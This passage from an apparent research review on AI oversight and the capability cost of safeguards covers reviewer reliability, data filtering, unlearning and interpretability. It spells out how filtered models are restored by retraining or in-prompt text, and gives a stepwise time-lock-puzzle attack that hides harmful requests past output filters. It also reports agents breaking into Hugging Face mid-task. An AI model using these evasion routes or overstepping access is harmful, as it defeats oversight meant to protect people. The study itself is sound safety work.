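The company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure does not cover other defects and incidents. A competent developer could have read almost any of these changes before the company used it. By the end, no person had reviewed about a third of them, though in many cases another program had.

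Reviewers also check less when they believe errors are rare. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the true error rate in drafts was 30%. When the experimenters told reviewers the true rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup. When they gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included none, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. If AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers will have more reason to check less, and a rare harmful solution will be more likely to get past them.

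### Can AI reviewers help?

AI reviewers could check work that people lack the time to check, and they do find real faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials at two major computer science conferences in which 92.1% of participants found the AI feedback helpful. Among theory-paper authors, 35.4% discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

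But several AI reviewers are less useful than the same number of people, because they tend to notice the same things. AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All three will miss it 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always miss the same flaws.

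People or agents also have to act on a review. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer that was given only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation". The stricter reviewer may not have been a good judge either, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

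AI reviewers may be most useful for suggesting harms that nobody has listed. If the hospital's managers had asked a language model what could go wrong with their schedule, it might well have mentioned continuity of care, a familiar concern in nursing. Each suggestion makes the list more complete, but however many there are, something may still be missing.

### Where premise 3 fails and where it stands

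Premise 3 fails when people can write down everything they want from an answer, have the resources to check it, and can keep it from having any effect until they have done so. Factoring, most pure mathematics, and many software components meet these conditions. Even a simple component needs a careful specification. If a sorting program is only required to return a list that is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. Once it does, people can safely use a sorting method that no programmer would have thought of.

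The premise holds when the harm depends on how an answer affects a world that nobody can fully describe, as with hospital schedules, new drugs and economic policies. People can rule out the harms they have listed, and small trials can reveal some others, but neither provides the guarantee that full control requires. The premise also holds when a system can do harm while it is still searching for an answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while looking for answers, so even a perfect check of their final answers would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

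For ordinary code and research, whether a solution is checked before it is used depends largely on how much checking people are willing to do. The company that He and colleagues studied could have limited the changes it accepted to those its developers had time to read properly, but it would then have lost much of the extra output it wanted from AI.

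## How much capability is lost when AI is made safer and more predictable?

A company that reviews every AI-written change before using it gives up some speed, and most other safeguards also reduce useful performance. AI researchers usually call this loss the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". If the loss is near zero, people can limit what a system does and still get almost all of its benefit.

The simplest way to measure how much capability a safeguard removes is to test a model with and without it and compare the scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the capability lost to safety training as the score on a set of general tests before the training minus the score afterwards. The result is negative if the training improved performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a loss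 that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes that some capability is always lost.

Researchers can also work out how much more computing power the safer model would need to match the other one. This difference may not show up in test scores, since two models may score the same even though one took a hundred times as much computing power to train. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also takes into account the work of fitting the safeguard into a company's training process, because developers are less likely to adopt a method that is hard to implement.

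Both measures depend on the tests used. Most tests use questions whose answers people already know, so they are good for checking whether a model has kept its ordinary abilities but poor for checking whether it can still find solutions nobody expected.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model with no knowledge of viruses is unlikely to find a new way to spread them. Developers can therefore make many harmful actions unlikely, without predicting any of them, by removing the relevant documents before training (*data filtering*) or trying to erase the knowledge afterwards (*unlearning*).

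In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They aimed to remove information about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested the models' knowledge of it with a public set of related but harmless questions. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the main training set. Milder versions used a second program to restore some of the flagged documents. Even the full two-step process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

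The filtered models did much worse on the target questions. When they had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, they scored between 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give, compared with 36% for the unfiltered model. On four general tests they averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. However, all four filtered versions scored 0.1 to 1.8 points lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Most of the gains came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

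The general tests also don't measure the loss to people who most need the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues excluded virology from their measures of general knowledge and harmless biology because it overlapped with the knowledge they were trying to remove. Their list of flagged terms included "inactivated vaccine", so a vaccine researcher would probably notice a loss that the average scores don't show.

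Filtering was far harder to undo than earlier safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further on the material that was filtered out. A few hundred steps of such training had usually defeated the safeguards that developers add after training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

That is still not much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Collecting the text may be the bigger obstacle, since O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for producing the documents and questions they used. Filtering therefore makes a model safer only as long as reversing it is too much trouble.

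The safeguard fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding *circuit breaking*, training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

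The same weakness could reduce the loss of capability, because a company that keeps its model on its own computers could give trusted vaccine researchers the missing documents and withhold them from everyone else.

### Where the losses fall

Filtering reduces capability partly because it removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that O'Brien and colleagues' filter had a precision of 44% in testing, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

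In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighboring field they wanted to keep. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their models kept more knowledge of biology than models trained with whole documents removed. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

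Shilov and colleagues left the unwanted text in the training data but confined what the model learned from it to a small set of parameters, which they then set to zero. Their method worked better than filtering when documents were mislabeled, but the model learned everything else about 6% more slowly. Maiwald and colleagues note that a developer using this approach could also keep a complete version of the model for trusted users.

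In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi compared four methods on models with about a billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in. Their own method filters out medical documents and then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, uses some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers, so zero means no loss. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical articles.

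| Method | General knowledge | Biology | Medicine | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Unlearning after training | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

With every method, the loss was largest in medicine and smallest in general knowledge. Biology was in between, probably because it overlaps so much with medicine. Adding suppression to document filtering caused a modest further loss in biology. Relearning then took about 20 times as much text as with filtering alone, but that was still only two million tokens, or about 16 novels.

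Maiwald and colleagues found an even cleaner separation in models trained on proteins. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of different sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models gained 99% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered ones did when predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. Filtering therefore removed almost no capability outside virology, but restoring the lost abilities cost at most about $80.

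Biology may be a favorable case for filtering because precise facts about dangerous viruses come from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well against general tendencies, such as toxic language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them.

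Großmann gives an example of how closely capability and risk can be tied. Suppose a model is told never to attack software and is then asked to write a secure chat program. It recognizes an unknown flaw in a widely used library and avoids it with an odd workaround. The model has obeyed its orders, but the workaround may show an attacker where the flaw is. It would be hard to prevent this without making the model worse at writing secure programs.

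### What a filter outside the model can miss

Developers could instead leave the knowledge in the model and put a filter between the model and its users. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter of this kind can work, given standard assumptions in cryptography.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which locks a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long calculation. In the best-known version, the sender multiplies two large primes and locks the message with a number produced by squaring repeatedly, dividing by the product each time and keeping only the remainder. The sender can use a shortcut to that number because they know the primes. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

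The attack works as follows.

1. An attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that takes longer to open than the filter is allowed to run.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent prompt, such as a request for a soup recipe. There are many ways to ask for one, and the choice among them can carry a message. Choosing one of 16 greetings, for example, carries four bits.
3. The filter cannot open the puzzle in time, so it cannot tell this prompt from an honest request for soup.
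4. The model has more computing time. It recovers the puzzle from the wording, opens it and follows the harmful request.

The model in step 4 must look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model is contrived, and they prove only that one exists, not that ordinary chatbots behave this way. They argue that attackers have often exploited cryptographic weaknesses that first seemed artificial.

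The theorem also assumes that the filter lets almost all innocent prompts through. A filter that accepted only a short list of approved sentences would leave very little room for hidden messages, but it would make the model much less useful. A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle, but it might double the computation needed for every answer, and people would need some reason to trust the filter.

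Checking the model's answers has a similar limit. Ball and colleagues prove that a filter can fail to recognize harmful answers even if it runs longer than the model. The result applies only where harm is difficult to recognize from the answer. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers to cut costs.

"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so safety has to come from inside the system. Its theorems support a narrower claim, that a filter with no access to a model's inner workings cannot protect people from every possible model. They do not count against filtering the training data, which changes the model itself, or against blocking an agent from opening certain files, which works however someone words the request.

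### Training models to behave safely

Early measurements of how much capability models lose in safety training were encouraging. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Amanda Askell and colleagues first studied this loss, known as the alignment tax, in 2021. The next year, researchers at Anthropic used people's ratings to train models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. The smaller models did worse on many tests after this training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. Other researchers later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

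Those models are long obsolete, and developers now train many models to reason at length before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects this ability. They trained separate copies of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on two sets of 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. The examples in DirectRefusal contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contained long reasoning. The researchers then asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and tested one model, s1.1-32B, on three sets of difficult mathematics and science problems.

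| Version of s1.1-32B | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain as well | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at these problems than it was before it learned to reason. For each percentage point of harmful answers removed, accuracy fell by about 0.52 points with DirectRefusal and about 0.24 points with SafeChain.

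Huang and colleagues think the trade-off may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But one of their results suggests that much of the loss does not come from making the model safer. When they trained another model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

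DirectRefusal may reduce capability so much because it teaches the model to think briefly about everything. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning. But brevity probably isn't the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and capability. The paper also describes a safety training method that preserves more capability by freezing the parameters most important for reasoning.

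More recent comparisons do not show a fixed conflict between reasoning and safety. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), researchers at Huawei tested 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were all reasoning models: two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and one from the Qwen3 series. But comparing finished models cannot show how much capability their developers gave up to make them safe. GPT-6.2 Astra is highly capable and has a low rate of cheating, but its loss cannot be measured this way either, because the public has no version without the safety training.

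The loss of capability can also differ greatly from one task to another. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports an experiment, repeated eight times, in which a model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Its scores on three tasks fell by an average of 11.4 points. The score on a routing task fell by 30.16 points, and the score for writing JSON, a structured data format, fell by 3.52. The score for extracting information fell by 0.55, too little to distinguish from chance.

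Losses were generally smaller on tasks that suited the format of the training examples, which suggests that better examples would reduce them. But adding examples of a task does not always protect it. JSON ability declined even though the training data included 171 related pairs, while extraction ability was preserved without any extraction examples.

### Making the inner workings readable

Engineers might predict a model's behavior better if they could understand how it works. This is very difficult in an ordinary neural network because each unit connects to many others. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves each unit with only a few connections. In the sparsest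 models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level, then counted the connections that remained. These *circuits* were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, which needs only nine connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another records which kind of mark opened it, and a later part of the network copies that record to the place where the quotation ends.

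Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. The researchers saw that it averaged a signal over all the preceding text. From this, they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Such lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models are easier to read than ordinary models of similar ability, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability might cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

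The trade-off between capability and readability improves as models grow. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. When the researchers enlarged the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to read. But they did not manage to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely to ever be as efficient as ordinary ones, so companies probably won't build their leading models this way.

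Developers could lose less capability by keeping the ordinary model and studying it through a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals and those of an ordinary model. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest using this method to study narrow but important behavior, such as deception. Developers would still have to pay for the research, but the ordinary model would keep all of its capability.

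Later work supports the idea that sparse models are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, even unlimited computing power would not make those models understandable.

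### Which costs could better engineering remove?

A safeguard unavoidably reduces capability when it forbids what makes a solution valuable. If the only way to solve a problem is a method that no overseer would approve beforehand, requiring approval leaves the problem unsolved. A quantilizer misses unexpectedly good solutions for a similar reason.

Großmann cites another unavoidable tradeoff, which Mattsson and colleagues used game theory to derive in a 2026 paper. If an AI system cannot tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest users also helps the malicious ones. A better filter cannot change this, but a reliable way of identifying users might.

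Other losses come from imperfect methods. For example, models can become less accurate when developers train them to give answers that a weaker system can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem as well as it can, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the answer. The solver then doesn't have to give up accuracy for clarity. The method would still fail when a solution can't be put in any form the checker can follow.

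Researchers can distinguish avoidable from unavoidable losses of capability by comparing methods at the same level of safety. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of their filters and compared models that had lost the same amount of medical capability. Some of the biology capability lost by filtering whole documents was avoidable, because filtering tokens preserved it. The loss under the best method found so far is an upper limit on the unavoidable loss, and a proof such as Mattsson and colleagues' can set a lower limit. Huang and colleagues' two training sets are harder to compare because they led to very different levels of safety.

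Repeating the comparison at several model sizes also helps. Glarou and Jaggi found that, for the same loss of general ability, suppression made relearning harder in larger models than in smaller ones. So at least some of the loss in their small models was due to their size rather than to the aim of removing medical knowledge.

None of these experiments directly measured the value of unforeseen solutions. Researchers could measure it by giving two systems problems whose answers are easy to check, letting one use any method and limiting the other to methods that experts approve in advance. The experts would also judge the first system's methods without knowing whether they had worked.

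Suppose the unrestricted system solves 80 of 100 problems, 60 by methods the experts would have approved and 20 by methods they would have rejected. The restricted system solves 50. At least 10 of the 30 lost solutions are due to poor engineering, because approved methods exist for 60 problems. At most 20 are due to the restriction itself, and perhaps fewer, since some of those problems may have an approved solution that neither system found.

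The experts could then read an explanation of each of the 20 methods they had rejected. If they then accepted 15, a rule that allowed any method with a convincing explanation would exclude at most five.
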